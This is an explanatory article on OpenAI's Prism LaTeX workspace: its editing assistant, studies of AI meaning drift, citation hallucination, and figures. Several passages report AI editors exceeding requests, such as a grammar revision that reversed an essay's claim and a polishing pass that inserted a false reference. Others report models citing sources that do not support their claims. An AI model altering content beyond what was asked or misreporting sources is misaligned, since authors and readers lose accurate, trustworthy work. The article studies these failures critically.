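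Prism saved a group of co-authors the price of one Overleaf subscription, not one each, because only the project's owner needs a paid plan. On Overleaf's free plan, a supervisor writing a paper with four students can invite only one of them. On a Standard plan, at $199 a year, the supervisor can invite all four, and they get the longer compile time and the full history on that project without paying. A student with no funding and a thesis that took a minute to compile had more reason to choose Prism, as did a large collaboration in which nobody had a paid account.

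Overleaf is the better choice for a group that revises a paper over many months, because its members can track one another's changes and connect the project to Git. Its Visual Editor also makes it easier for people who dislike reading source. The Hacker News user crazygringo, a programmer, couldn't write prose in LaTeX markup and needed italics to look like italics, as they do in the Visual Editor. A group that starts a paper in December 2026 can finish it in Prism only before the new year.

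## How GPT-5.2 revises prose and equations

An author revises a passage in Prism by typing a request in the chat box, such as "shorten this paragraph" or "check that this sentence agrees with equation 1". At launch, GPT-5.2 Thinking handled these requests. The assistant proposes an edit directly in the source, the author clicks Keep or Undo, and the result appears in the PDF after the next compilation. When HKUST Library tried Prism in February 2026, its testers had to confirm every change, even a corrected typo.

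OpenAI promised direct edits "when requested", so an author can also ask whether an argument holds and read the answer in the chat before deciding whether to change the text.

Recompiling shows whether an edit is valid LaTeX but not whether its content is true, so the paper's accuracy depends on how carefully the author reads each edit before keeping it.

### What the model can see

In its launch post, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 drafts and revises with the full document as context, including the surrounding text, equations, citations, figures and overall structure. An author can therefore ask it to use section 2's notation in section 5 without pasting in either section.

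InfoQ (2026) added earlier revisions of the paper to this list. OpenAI's post doesn't mention them, and Seah found no document history in Prism six weeks after launch, so InfoQ may have been mistaken.

OpenAI has not explained how Prism chooses context in a long project. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A ten-page paper fits easily, but a doctoral thesis with its bibliography and data tables may not. An editor can send the model only the passages that seem relevant, or let it open files as it needs them. Either way, the model can miss relevant text. If it doesn't receive the definition of a symbol from chapter 2, it may use the symbol differently in chapter 7.

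The phrase "full document" suggests that Prism sends the model the entire paper, but OpenAI gave no maximum length and didn't say whether Prism warns the author when it leaves something out. OpenAI also didn't say whether the model could see the finished PDF or co-authors' comments, or how long it reasoned about each request. Until OpenAI explains this, anyone working on a long paper is safer naming the relevant files and equations in the request.

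### Correcting a claim about variance

Suppose a paper contains this passage:

```latex
The mean of $n$ independent measurements has variance
\begin{equation} \label{eq:varmean}
\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.
\end{equation}
Quadrupling the sample size therefore halves the variance.
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement, and n is the number of measurements. The equation is correct. The variances of independent measurements add, so the sum of n measurements has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n.

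The last sentence is wrong, as an example with σ = 10 shows:

| Number of measurements | Variance of the mean, σ²/n | Standard error, σ/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Taking four times as many measurements reduces the variance of the sample mean from 4 to 1. This halves the standard error, which is the square root of that variance and gives the typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean.

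If the author asks Prism to check the sentence against the equation, a good edit replaces one term and leaves the rest alone:

> Quadrupling the sample size therefore halves the **standard error**.

Two other edits would make the sentence true. The assistant could write that quadrupling the sample *quarters* the variance, or that *doubling* the sample halves it. The equation doesn't show which of the three the author meant, but the assistant has access to the whole document and may find evidence elsewhere in it. If the next paragraph explains why the researchers took 100 measurements instead of 25, "quadrupling" has to stay. If every table in the paper gives standard errors, changing "variance" to "standard error" fits best.

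Here is a worse edit, which reads more smoothly than the original:

> Quadrupling the sample size therefore makes the measurements twice as precise.

The mean is more precise, but the individual measurements still have a standard deviation of 10. The edit has turned a claim about the mean into a false claim about the measurements, and an author reading for style could easily click Keep.

The assistant could also change the equation to fit the sentence. If the variance were σ²/√n, it would be 20 for 25 measurements and 10 for 100, so quadrupling the sample would halve it. The text and the equation would then agree, but both would be wrong. An author who knows the equation is right should therefore say so and ask for a correction to the sentence, rather than ask only for the two to be consistent.

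Even the good edit relies on the passage's unsupported claim that the measurements are independent. If the researchers measured 25 patients four times each, the 100 results are not independent, and the corrected sentence probably exaggerates the benefit of the larger sample. The assistant can't catch this unless the paper describes how the researchers collected the data.

### Renaming a symbol throughout a paper

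Now suppose the paper also has a section on optics, where n stands for the refractive index of glass. A reviewer finds this confusing and asks the author to write N for the number of measurements. The author has to change some of the n's but not others:

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text | `The mean of $n$ independent measurements` | `The mean of $N$ independent measurements` |
| Equation | `\frac{\sigma^2}{n}` | `\frac{\sigma^2}{N}` |
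| Figure caption | `Standard error for $n = 25$ and $n = 100$` | `Standard error for $N = 25$ and $N = 100$` |
| Optics section | `refractive index $n = 1.5$` | No change |
| LaTeX command | `\begin{equation}` | No change |

Find-and-replace doesn't work well here. Replacing every n would damage words and commands, turning `\begin` into `\begiN`. Replacing only `$n$` would correct the sentence but miss the equation and the caption. A language model can use the surrounding words to tell a sample size from a refractive index, so the author can request the whole change at once. OpenAI had this kind of work in mind when it advertised help with equations and figures from an AI that "understands how those elements relate across the paper".

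If the assistant misses one n, the paper still compiles, because both letters are valid. The author should search the source for any that remain and check the figures too, because editing a caption doesn't change an n on the axis of an imported image.

An author who expects to change notation can avoid most of this work by defining a command in the preamble, such as `\newcommand{\samplesize}{n}`, and writing `\samplesize` wherever the symbol should appear. Changing n to N in that definition then updates the symbol throughout the paper at the next compilation, without changing any n that stands for the refractive index.

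### Proofreading, paper review and voice

OpenAI's help page suggests asking Prism to proofread a section for errors, gaps in logic and unclear wording. An ordinary grammar checker would miss the mistake in the sentence about variance because the sentence is grammatical. To find it, the assistant has to compare the sentence with the equation above it.

HKUST Library considered Prism's suggestions more context-aware than those of a generic grammar checker, but did not test the two on the same text. It also saw the assistant check some handwritten chemical equations, find that they were unbalanced, and balance them. This is an easier test than the variance example, because the answer can be determined by counting the atoms on each side, without working out what the author meant.

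By May 2026 the help page also mentioned a skill called Paper Review, which OpenAI hadn't announced at launch. A skill is a stored set of instructions for a recurring task, so the author doesn't have to write a long prompt each time. OpenAI says Paper Review gives editorial and factual feedback, but doesn't say what it checks or how often its criticisms are right.

*PaperMentor* (2026) describes a similar assistant for Overleaf in more detail. The assistant has 12 specialised agents, which use more than 40 skill files to review matters such as methods, results and terminology. To evaluate it, 14 AI researchers annotated its comments on 80 papers. A similar test of Paper Review would show how many of its comments were worth acting on.

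There is some evidence that AI reviewers look for different things from human ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each of the 9,000 papers had one review by a person and one that a detection program classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews averaged slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10) and commented more often on reproducibility, while the human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity. The reviews did not come from Prism, but an author who rehearses for peer review with an AI might not learn that people will find the paper hard to follow.

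The ambiguity of spoken mathematics helps explain why OpenAI offered voice editing for simple changes. If an author says "sigma squared over n plus one", the assistant could write σ²/(n + 1) or σ²/n + 1. With σ = 10 and n = 25, the first is about 3.85 and the second is 5. Deleting a sentence or replacing a word by voice is less risky. The author can see how the assistant interpreted the request, then choose Keep or Undo.

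### GPT-5.2's scores in mathematics and science

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about six weeks before Prism. OpenAI published these scores alongside those of the previous model:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 88.1% | 92.4% |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3: expert-level mathematics | 31.0% | 40.3% |
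| FrontierMath, tier 4: the hardest problems | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| CharXiv: questions about scientific figures | 80.3% | 88.7% |

OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) also describes a new proof. More data does not always reduce the average error of a standard statistical method, even for some simple problems. Researchers had not settled whether it does in the basic case where the data follow a bell curve with a known mean and an unknown spread. GPT-5.2 Pro proved that more data always helps in this case, without a proof outline or intermediate steps from the researchers, who then checked the proof and had outside experts review it. GPT-5.2 Pro was a stronger version than the GPT-5.2 Thinking model in Prism, so Prism's users did not necessarily have access to the same ability.

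These results are now out of date. By September 2026, the best models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. Prism used GPT-5.2 for only five weeks. On 4 March 2026, Neowin reported that OpenAI had moved it to GPT-5.3.

The scores show that GPT-5.2 had more than enough mathematical ability to correct the sentence about variance, but they don't measure how well it edited papers. GPQA Diamond uses multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. An editor has to find the problem first, perhaps in a paragraph nobody has asked about, and there are often several good ways to fix it. An editor also has to leave correct sentences alone, but none of the tests in the table penalises a model for changing them.

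The conditions differed as well. OpenAI ran GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath at maximum reasoning effort, and let the model use Python for FrontierMath. It hasn't said how much reasoning effort Prism's free assistant used. A proper test of editing would give the assistant papers in which experts had inserted mistakes, then count how many mistakes it corrected and how many true statements it made false.

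### Evidence that AI editing changes meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues ran two experiments on how AI affects the meaning of essays. In the first, they asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, while the other 45 wrote without AI. About half of the 55 relied heavily on the model. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among the people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20 out of 100 people without AI had written neutral essays, about 34 out of 100 heavy users would have.

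This experiment tested drafting more than editing. Heavy users had the model generate at least 40% of their text, while light users wrote essays much like those of the group without AI. Participants also chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The random assignment therefore doesn't prove that the model made the heavy users' essays neutral.

The second experiment is closer to what Prism does. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same original drafts. They converted each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how far each revision had moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved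 the essays short distances in different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

The distance depended heavily on the instruction. These are the figures for GPT-5 mini when it worked without the expert's feedback:

| Instruction | Shift in meaning |
|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | 0.240 |
| Expand with more detail | 0.361 |

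Abdulhai and colleagues call the second instruction a "minimal" edit and conclude that even minimal edits change the meaning considerably. But their prompt told the model to rewrite the essay, so a large shift is unsurprising. Asking only for grammar corrections had a much smaller effect. That effect grew when the models also received the expert's feedback, probably because the feedback asked for changes to the content as well. Measured with a second type of embedding, GPT-5 mini's shift rose from 0.013 to 0.042.

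A revision that barely shifts a text's embedding can still contain a serious mistake. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. In a grammar revision, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, and removed "perhaps". In a scientific paper, changing "may cause" to "causes" makes the sentence shorter and more direct, but the data may not support the stronger claim.

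Abdulhai and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 or ask any model to edit a scientific paper. The opinion essays in their experiment also lack the equations and results that a scientist can check a sentence against. The experiment still gives Prism's users a good reason to make narrow requests. "Correct the grammar in this paragraph and don't change any claim" leaves less room for error than "improve this section", and leaves the user less to check.

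There is little evidence on Prism itself. HKUST Library reviewed several examples but did not count how many edits were correct. It was disappointed that an AI agent in Prism, when adding five papers to a section on related work, summarised all five in two sentences. The assistant's answers can also vary. Seah asked it twice to suggest references for the same document and got different lists.

*Bibby AI*, the paper about a competing editor, reports that on its collection of 500 LaTeX errors, Prism identified 78.3% and fixed 64.1%, while Bibby fixed 83.7%. These were compile errors, so the results don't measure how well Prism revises prose. They may also be unreliable for LaTeX, because it is unclear what Bibby's developers tested. The paper describes Prism as running on GPT-4o, seeing at most 50 lines of source, and leaving users to apply fixes by hand, but OpenAI named a different model,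 and HKUST Library saw edits appear in the document. The paper's reference for Prism is an OpenAI report dated 2024, two years before the launch.

### More papers, and weaker ones

Some researchers objected to Prism because they feared it would add to a flood of poor papers, as Ars Technica reported in *New OpenAI tool renews fears that “AI slop” will overwhelm scientific research*. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears* discussed that report and added that AI research itself already had this problem.

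Soon after the launch, Raphael Wimmer, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, used Prism to write up an experiment that had never taken place. The write-up took 54 seconds. "Clogging the scientific publishing pipeline has never been easier," he wrote on Bluesky.

Ars Technica noted that Prism was a tool for writing and formatting and did not conduct research, although OpenAI's broader claims blurred the distinction. But a weak or invented paper may need only convincing text. OpenAI also promoted Prism for more than polishing drafts. In a press demonstration that Engadget attended, an OpenAI employee used it to generate a lesson plan for a graduate course on general relativity and a set of problems for the students.

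The largest study behind this debate is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, a month before Prism launched. They analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and used a program to look for signs of AI writing in the abstracts. Researchers who started using AI then posted more papers than similar researchers who didn't. The increase was 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

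The increase was greatest among researchers who probably wrote English as a second language. It was 89.3% on bioRxiv for people with Asian names at institutions in Asia, compared with 23.7% on arXiv for people with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern suggests that some of the additional papers contained sound research that had previously taken too long to write up in English.

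Other results supported the critics. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they showed signs of AI. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. Editors can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, though, especially here, because papers posted in early 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review.

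Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) soon raised a serious objection to the figures for output in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. The study assumed that each researcher had started using AI in the month of the first paper that the program flagged. If the program flags 10% of papers at random, a researcher who posts one paper in a month has a 10% chance of a flag, while one who posts five has a 41% chance, so the assumed starting month is likely to be a busy one. The month before it contains no flagged papers by definition, so it is likely to be a quiet one. When the researcher later returns to a normal rate, output appears to have risen since that quiet month, even though nothing has changed. In a simple model, flagging 10% of papers produces a false increase of about 11%, and flagging 30% produces one of about 43%.

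Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis with flags unrelated to AI. When they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", they got an increase as large as the one from the AI detector. Random flags produced a slightly smaller increase. They concluded only that this method couldn't show an effect of AI on output, not that AI has no effect.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, acknowledged the problem but argued that it explained only part of the increase. They identified AI users from papers posted in 2023, then compared those users' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. This avoided the false increase caused by measuring from the month before the first flag. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% when they counted only the clearest signs of AI. This comparison had no control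 group, so it may include growth that would have happened anyway. Another comparison, with a control group that included people who adopted AI later, gave an increase of about 7%, which they considered a lower limit.

The link between AI use and output therefore seems real but smaller than reported in *Science*, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. The objection concerned only the number of papers, so it doesn't affect the finding about complex language. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), a study of about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, takes a more sceptical view of AI's influence. None of this research measured Prism, and the preprints in the *Science* study date from at least 19 months before Prism's launch.

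### Does Prism keep researchers in control?

During the press demonstration, OpenAI's Kevin Weil acknowledged critics' concerns about volume, quality and trust, but argued against keeping AI at a distance or letting it work invisibly. He proposed building it into scientific work "in ways that preserve accountability and keep researchers in control". He also said scientists remained responsible for checking their references.

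Prism's design supports this argument when the author is careful, because the author can see each edit next to the text it affects and reject it. In the variance example, the author can compare the old and new sentences before accepting the change.

But an author can approve a bad edit. The claim that the measurements are "twice as precise" is easy to spot, but the author still has to recognize why it is wrong. People may also be too easily satisfied with what AI writes. The heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' first experiment found their essays less creative and less like their own writing, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without AI.

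It is harder for other people to tell what the assistant changed. Prism's feature list did not include tracked changes, so a co-author who opened the paper later might not notice that the assistant had altered a claim. OpenAI's launch post and help page describe no way to mark sentences the assistant wrote. A journal receives ordinary LaTeX files and has to rely on the author to disclose any use of AI.

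Weil's argument doesn't address the critics' concern about the number of papers. Wimmer was in full control of Prism while using it to write up an experiment that never happened. Keep and Undo let authors reject unwanted edits, but they don't protect journals from authors who want to submit poor work. Prism itself may not have added much to the problem, since anyone could already generate a paper in ChatGPT and paste it into Overleaf.

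By the end of February 2026, authors using Prism could run several AI agents at once on different tasks, although HKUST Library found that the agents still needed approval before applying changes. In March, OpenAI added Codex, which could compile a paper, inspect the result and revise the paper again automatically. An author has more to read after several such rounds than after a single corrected sentence, and is more likely to miss a changed claim.

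## Finding and managing citations

To cite earlier work, an author has to find a relevant publication, record it correctly in the bibliography file, and cite it for a claim it supports. Prism's assistant could help with each step. A mistake at any step can leave a reference that looks normal in the PDF.

### Searching for literature

At launch, OpenAI said Prism could search for relevant papers, for example on arXiv, and revise the manuscript in light of them. The assistant could take the topic from the draft, so the author didn't have to think of search terms. In its May 2026 help page, OpenAI suggested asking Prism to add a bibliography, including related work the author might have missed. By July, OpenAI's product page showed a "Find literature" button and a panel of results with each paper's title, authors, year and journal.

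In the press demonstration Engadget attended, an OpenAI employee used GPT-5.2 to find papers related to a draft, work them into the text and write the bibliography. Asked whether ChatGPT might generate fake citations, Kevin Weil said that scientists still had to verify their references, but that "it can certainly speed up the process".

OpenAI has not said which sources Prism searched besides arXiv. The gap matters little to a physicist, but arXiv holds few of the papers that a surgeon or a historian needs. Journals later published revised versions of many arXiv preprints, so an author may need to replace the preprint's record with the journal article's.

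Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, compared AI literature searches with those of experts. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic chose the most important papers, 194 in all. Students from outside the projects gave the same task to the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini, all with web search. For each system, the expert and the AI both chose less than 6% of the papers on their combined list.

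That figure overstates the disagreement, because a paper counted as a match only if both had put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited". The experts judged 119 of Deep Research's additional papers relevant and 20 irrelevant. But the AI systems mostly followed the keywords in the project description, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. An author who relied only on such a search could miss a field's founding paper.

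### From a paper to a record

Once the author has chosen a paper, the assistant has to add a record to the bibliography file and a citation command to the text. The ten-line paper about *E* = *mc*² cites Einstein, and its record could look like this:

```bibtex
@article{einstein,
  author  = {Einstein, Albert},
  title   = {{Ist die Trägheit eines Körpers von seinem
              Energieinhalt abhängig?}},
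  journal = {Annalen der Physik},
  volume  = {323},
  number  = {13},
  pages   = {639--641},
  year    = {1905},
  doi     = {10.1002/andp.19053231314}
}
```

The DOI is a permanent identifier that leads to the article on the publisher's site. The second pair of braces around the title keeps the German nouns capitalized in reference styles that would otherwise lowercase them.

An editor can copy these details from a database or have a language model write them. OpenAI hasn't said which method Prism used. The difference matters because a model can produce a page number or DOI that is plausible but wrong.

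A retraction in July 2026 shows how badly this can go. The journal *PNAS* withdrew a commentary on the ageing brain, as 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, reported. Its two authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, which are numbers that identify biomedical articles, and had it turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references turned out to be untraceable. The authors already had the identifiers, so an ordinary reference manager could have looked up the details without a language model. (*PNAS* also objected to an AI-generated figure.)

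### The Zotero connection

Zotero is an open-source reference manager. Researchers can save papers to a personal library, sort them into collections and attach PDFs and notes, according to TRU's *Citation Management*, a university library guide. Zotero also syncs the library across their devices and can generate citations from it.

OpenAI did not mention Zotero in its launch post, but the help page covered the connection by May, and in July the product page advertised "Sync with Zotero (citation search)". Authors could use the connection to cite papers they had already collected, with the details stored in Zotero. These details can contain mistakes too, but an author has normally seen a paper before saving it, so is unlikely to cite one that doesn't exist.

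Prism offered unlimited collaborators, but as of May it could not import Zotero's group libraries. These are shared collections to which several people can add sources and notes, as University of Memphis' *How can I use Zotero to collaborate on a research project?* explains. A team could export its group library from Zotero as a .bib file and upload it to the project, but would have to repeat this whenever somebody added a source.

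The connection could also get stuck after a user changed Zotero accounts or access keys. Only OpenAI's support staff could then unlink the old account, and they needed the user's numeric Zotero ID, not the username.

### When a citation appears as a question mark

Prism users sometimes found "[?]" in place of a citation in the PDF, even though they had uploaded a bibliography file. OpenAI suggests making sure that the main document includes the `\bibliographystyle` and `\bibliography` commands, as the ten-line paper does.

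A wrong file name has the same effect as leaving these commands out. If the file is called references.bib, `\bibliography{refs}` won't load it. The citation keys may also not match, for example if the text has `\cite{einstein1905}` but the record's key is `einstein`. This can easily happen when one co-author imports records from Zotero and another has the assistant write them, because Zotero and the assistant may form keys differently. If the file names and keys all match, refreshing the page may fix the problem.

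The question mark is a nuisance, but it at least tells the author that something is wrong.

### Three errors that LaTeX cannot detect

The ten-line paper states that a body at rest has energy in proportion to its mass. Suppose the assistant supports this sentence with one of the following references:

| Reference | Error | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Max Planck, "The Energy of Bodies at Rest", *Annalen der Physik*, 1906 | The article does not exist | Search for the title in a database or the journal's index |
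| Einstein's article above, but with the DOI 10.1002/andp.19053221004 | The DOI belongs to "Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper", another article Einstein published in 1905 | Follow the DOI and compare the title with the record |
| Einstein's "Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper", with every detail correct | The article introduces special relativity but does not state that a body's energy at rest is proportional to its mass | Read the article |

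All of these compile without a warning. LaTeX checks that the key in the citation command matches a record, but it doesn't look up the work or compare it with the sentence citing it. In each case the PDF shows a number in the text and a normal entry in the reference list. The wrong DOI may not appear until the author switches to a journal style that prints DOIs, because the `plain` style omits them. Prism's "Fix with AI" button doesn't help here because LaTeX reports no error.

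A title search would expose the invented Planck article but not the other two mistakes, because both of Einstein's articles exist. Following the DOI would expose the mismatch in the second row, but in the third row it would open the article named in the record. A program that tests only whether links work would accept both rows. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of AI research agents, therefore checks separately whether a link opens, whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the claim.

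Checking that a source supports the sentence citing it takes the longest. When the assistant proposes a sentence with a citation, the author can't see the passage it relies on. It helps to ask the assistant which passage that is, then find it in the original paper. If the passage isn't there, the author should reject the citation even if the source is real.

### How often AI systems get references wrong

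The studies below all tested models through ChatGPT or APIs rather than in Prism, where the search tools and instructions may be different.

The closest evidence comes from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, who tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model in Prism at launch. They wrote research questions based on arXiv papers, half of them little known and half highly cited, and followed each with two more questions. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looked up the sources and read them, including the PDFs, for up to 1,500 claims per model:

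| Model | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the false references, but GPT-5.2 Thinking still made unsupported claims about half the time. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found, so they often wrote about papers without reading them in full. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and the judge made mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether a reference was right, but only 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The gap is too large for the judge's mistakes to explain. Unsupported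 claims were more common than false references, and an author who checks only that each reference exists will miss them.

Two studies sorted references by whether the details were correct. Hell and colleagues did this for the papers that the AI systems had suggested and the experts had not. Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, asked ChatGPT for three references on each of 15 aspects of treating broken bones that pierce the skin. All the systems had web search:

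| System and date | References | Fully correct | Real, with errors | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, mid-2025 | 196 | 46 | 149 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, mid-2025 | 139 | 108 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mid-2025 | 306 | 57 | 228 | 21 |
| ChatGPT-5.3, March 2026 | 45 | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5, July 2026 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT-5.3 has the same version number as the model Prism adopted that March, but its poor result comes from a single session. The 15 unverifiable references could include real books and guidelines, since Kutluay and Kondil accepted only journal articles. Of the 11 correct references, 8 were the same review article, repeated under different headings. ChatGPT Pro 5.5's perfect result suggests that better search and checking can largely solve the problem, but it covers only one physics project, which is too small a sample to establish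 an error rate.

The length of the list may also matter. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in cardiology when it limited lists to ten papers. In longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were untraceable, all of them after the eleventh item. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, on orthopaedic guidelines, found that 195 of 2,736 references, or about 7%, were fabricated.

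In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked only for bibliography records in the format shown above. With search switched on, the models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were right in every field (46.1% for GPT-5). Most of the errors were omissions, such as a missing issue number or DOI, and the models made up only 1.8% of the fields.

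The models were least accurate on recent papers. They got 92.7% of the fields right for famous older papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. For page numbers, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 41.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Authors often search the literature to find recent work, so the records they most need from the assistant are also the least reliable.

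Rao and Callison-Burch then had the models correct their records against ones retrieved through Zotero's software, which raised the share of perfect records to 78.3%. The test somewhat favours this method, because the researchers had used the same software to compile many of the correct answers. But it makes sense to copy an existing record instead of asking a model to reconstruct it.

Links are easier to repair. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web links in AI answers had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of links that didn't work fell below 1%. Such a tool would not detect a working DOI that leads to the wrong paper.

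Without search, the results are much worse. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found no consistent benefit from online search, whereas *HalluHard* found a large improvement.

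### False references in accepted papers

Authors and reviewers miss some of these errors. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers at four computer-science conferences. At two of them, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, roughly one paper in twenty from 2025 had at least two references that were probably false. They counted a reference as false if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, but not for ordinary mistakes such as a wrong year.

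GPTZero, a start-up that makes AI-detection software, gave a lower figure for NeurIPS. It scanned 4,841 accepted papers and published 100 confirmed false citations from 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Fortune (2026) reported at least 53 such papers, each of which had gone through at least three reviewers. The estimates differ partly because GPTZero listed confirmed cases, while Russinovich and colleagues counted likely ones.

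Other fields of computing have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half came from the most recent event, EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 false references in 14 papers, and 2.3% of the papers at the 2026 SIGCSE conference had at least one.

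The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which covers 111 million references in preprints and biomedical papers. It estimates that 146,932 citations in 2025 were to works that did not exist. Some references had untraceable titles even before language models, so the estimate allows for this earlier error rate, as preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) explains. Prism could not have caused any of these cases, because OpenAI launched it in January 2026.

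Automatic checkers can also raise false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 939 citations in AI survey papers that a checker had failed to verify. The checker had probably misread the text of the reference in 78.5% of these cases, and only 5.1% of the citations seemed to refer to works that did not exist. An author should therefore look up a flagged reference before deleting it. Checking a whole paper costs about four cents with the tool that Russinovich and colleagues released.

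Maxim Topaz, a health-AI researcher at Columbia University, began studying false references after a chatbot inserted one into a commentary that Topaz had asked it to polish. Topaz checked the citations through several rounds of revision but missed it, and a journal editor noticed. Topaz described the resulting audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers in an interview with 林 (2026), published in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The number of false references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

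Topaz had asked only for help with the writing. Prism's assistant could edit both the text and the bibliography file, so users had reason to check for new citations even when they had asked it only to improve the prose.

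## Diagrams, figures and data plots

A wrong figure, like a false reference, can compile without a warning. How to check it depends on what the author started with: a finished image, a photograph of a drawing, or a file of measurements. Prism handled each of these differently, and OpenAI did not add all the functions at once:

| Task | What the author supplies | What Prism produces | Available from |
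|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a figure or table | An image, or the contents of the table | LaTeX commands for the layout, caption and label | Launch |
| Converting a picture | A photograph or screenshot | A LaTeX formula or a TikZ drawing | Launch |
| Computing a plot | A data file | Calculations and a graph | 4 March 2026 |

In its launch post, OpenAI covered figures and image conversion but didn't mention running code or analysing data.

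### Placing a figure or table

OpenAI's help page suggests requests such as "Create a 4×4 table" or "Add a figure with a caption". For a photograph of a reactor, the assistant might propose this:

```latex
\begin{figure}
  \centering
  \includegraphics[width=0.7\linewidth]{reactor}
  \caption{The test reactor.}
  \label{fig:reactor}
\end{figure}
```

LaTeX moves a figure to a place with enough room, often the top of a page, so the text should refer to it by number and not as "the picture below". Inside the figure, `\label` must come after `\caption`, which sets the number that the label records. If the assistant puts the label first, the paper still compiles, but the reference prints the section number. A reference to Figure 1 in Section 4 would then read "Figure 4".

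OpenAI's help page doesn't list the image formats that Prism accepts. A user who had trouble uploading images in May 2026 asked about this on OpenAI's forum, in *I'm unable to upload files in Prism*, but the person who replied didn't work for OpenAI and only suggested the help page. PDF, PNG and JPEG files are the safest choices because the usual TeX engine reads them directly.

### Converting a handwritten equation

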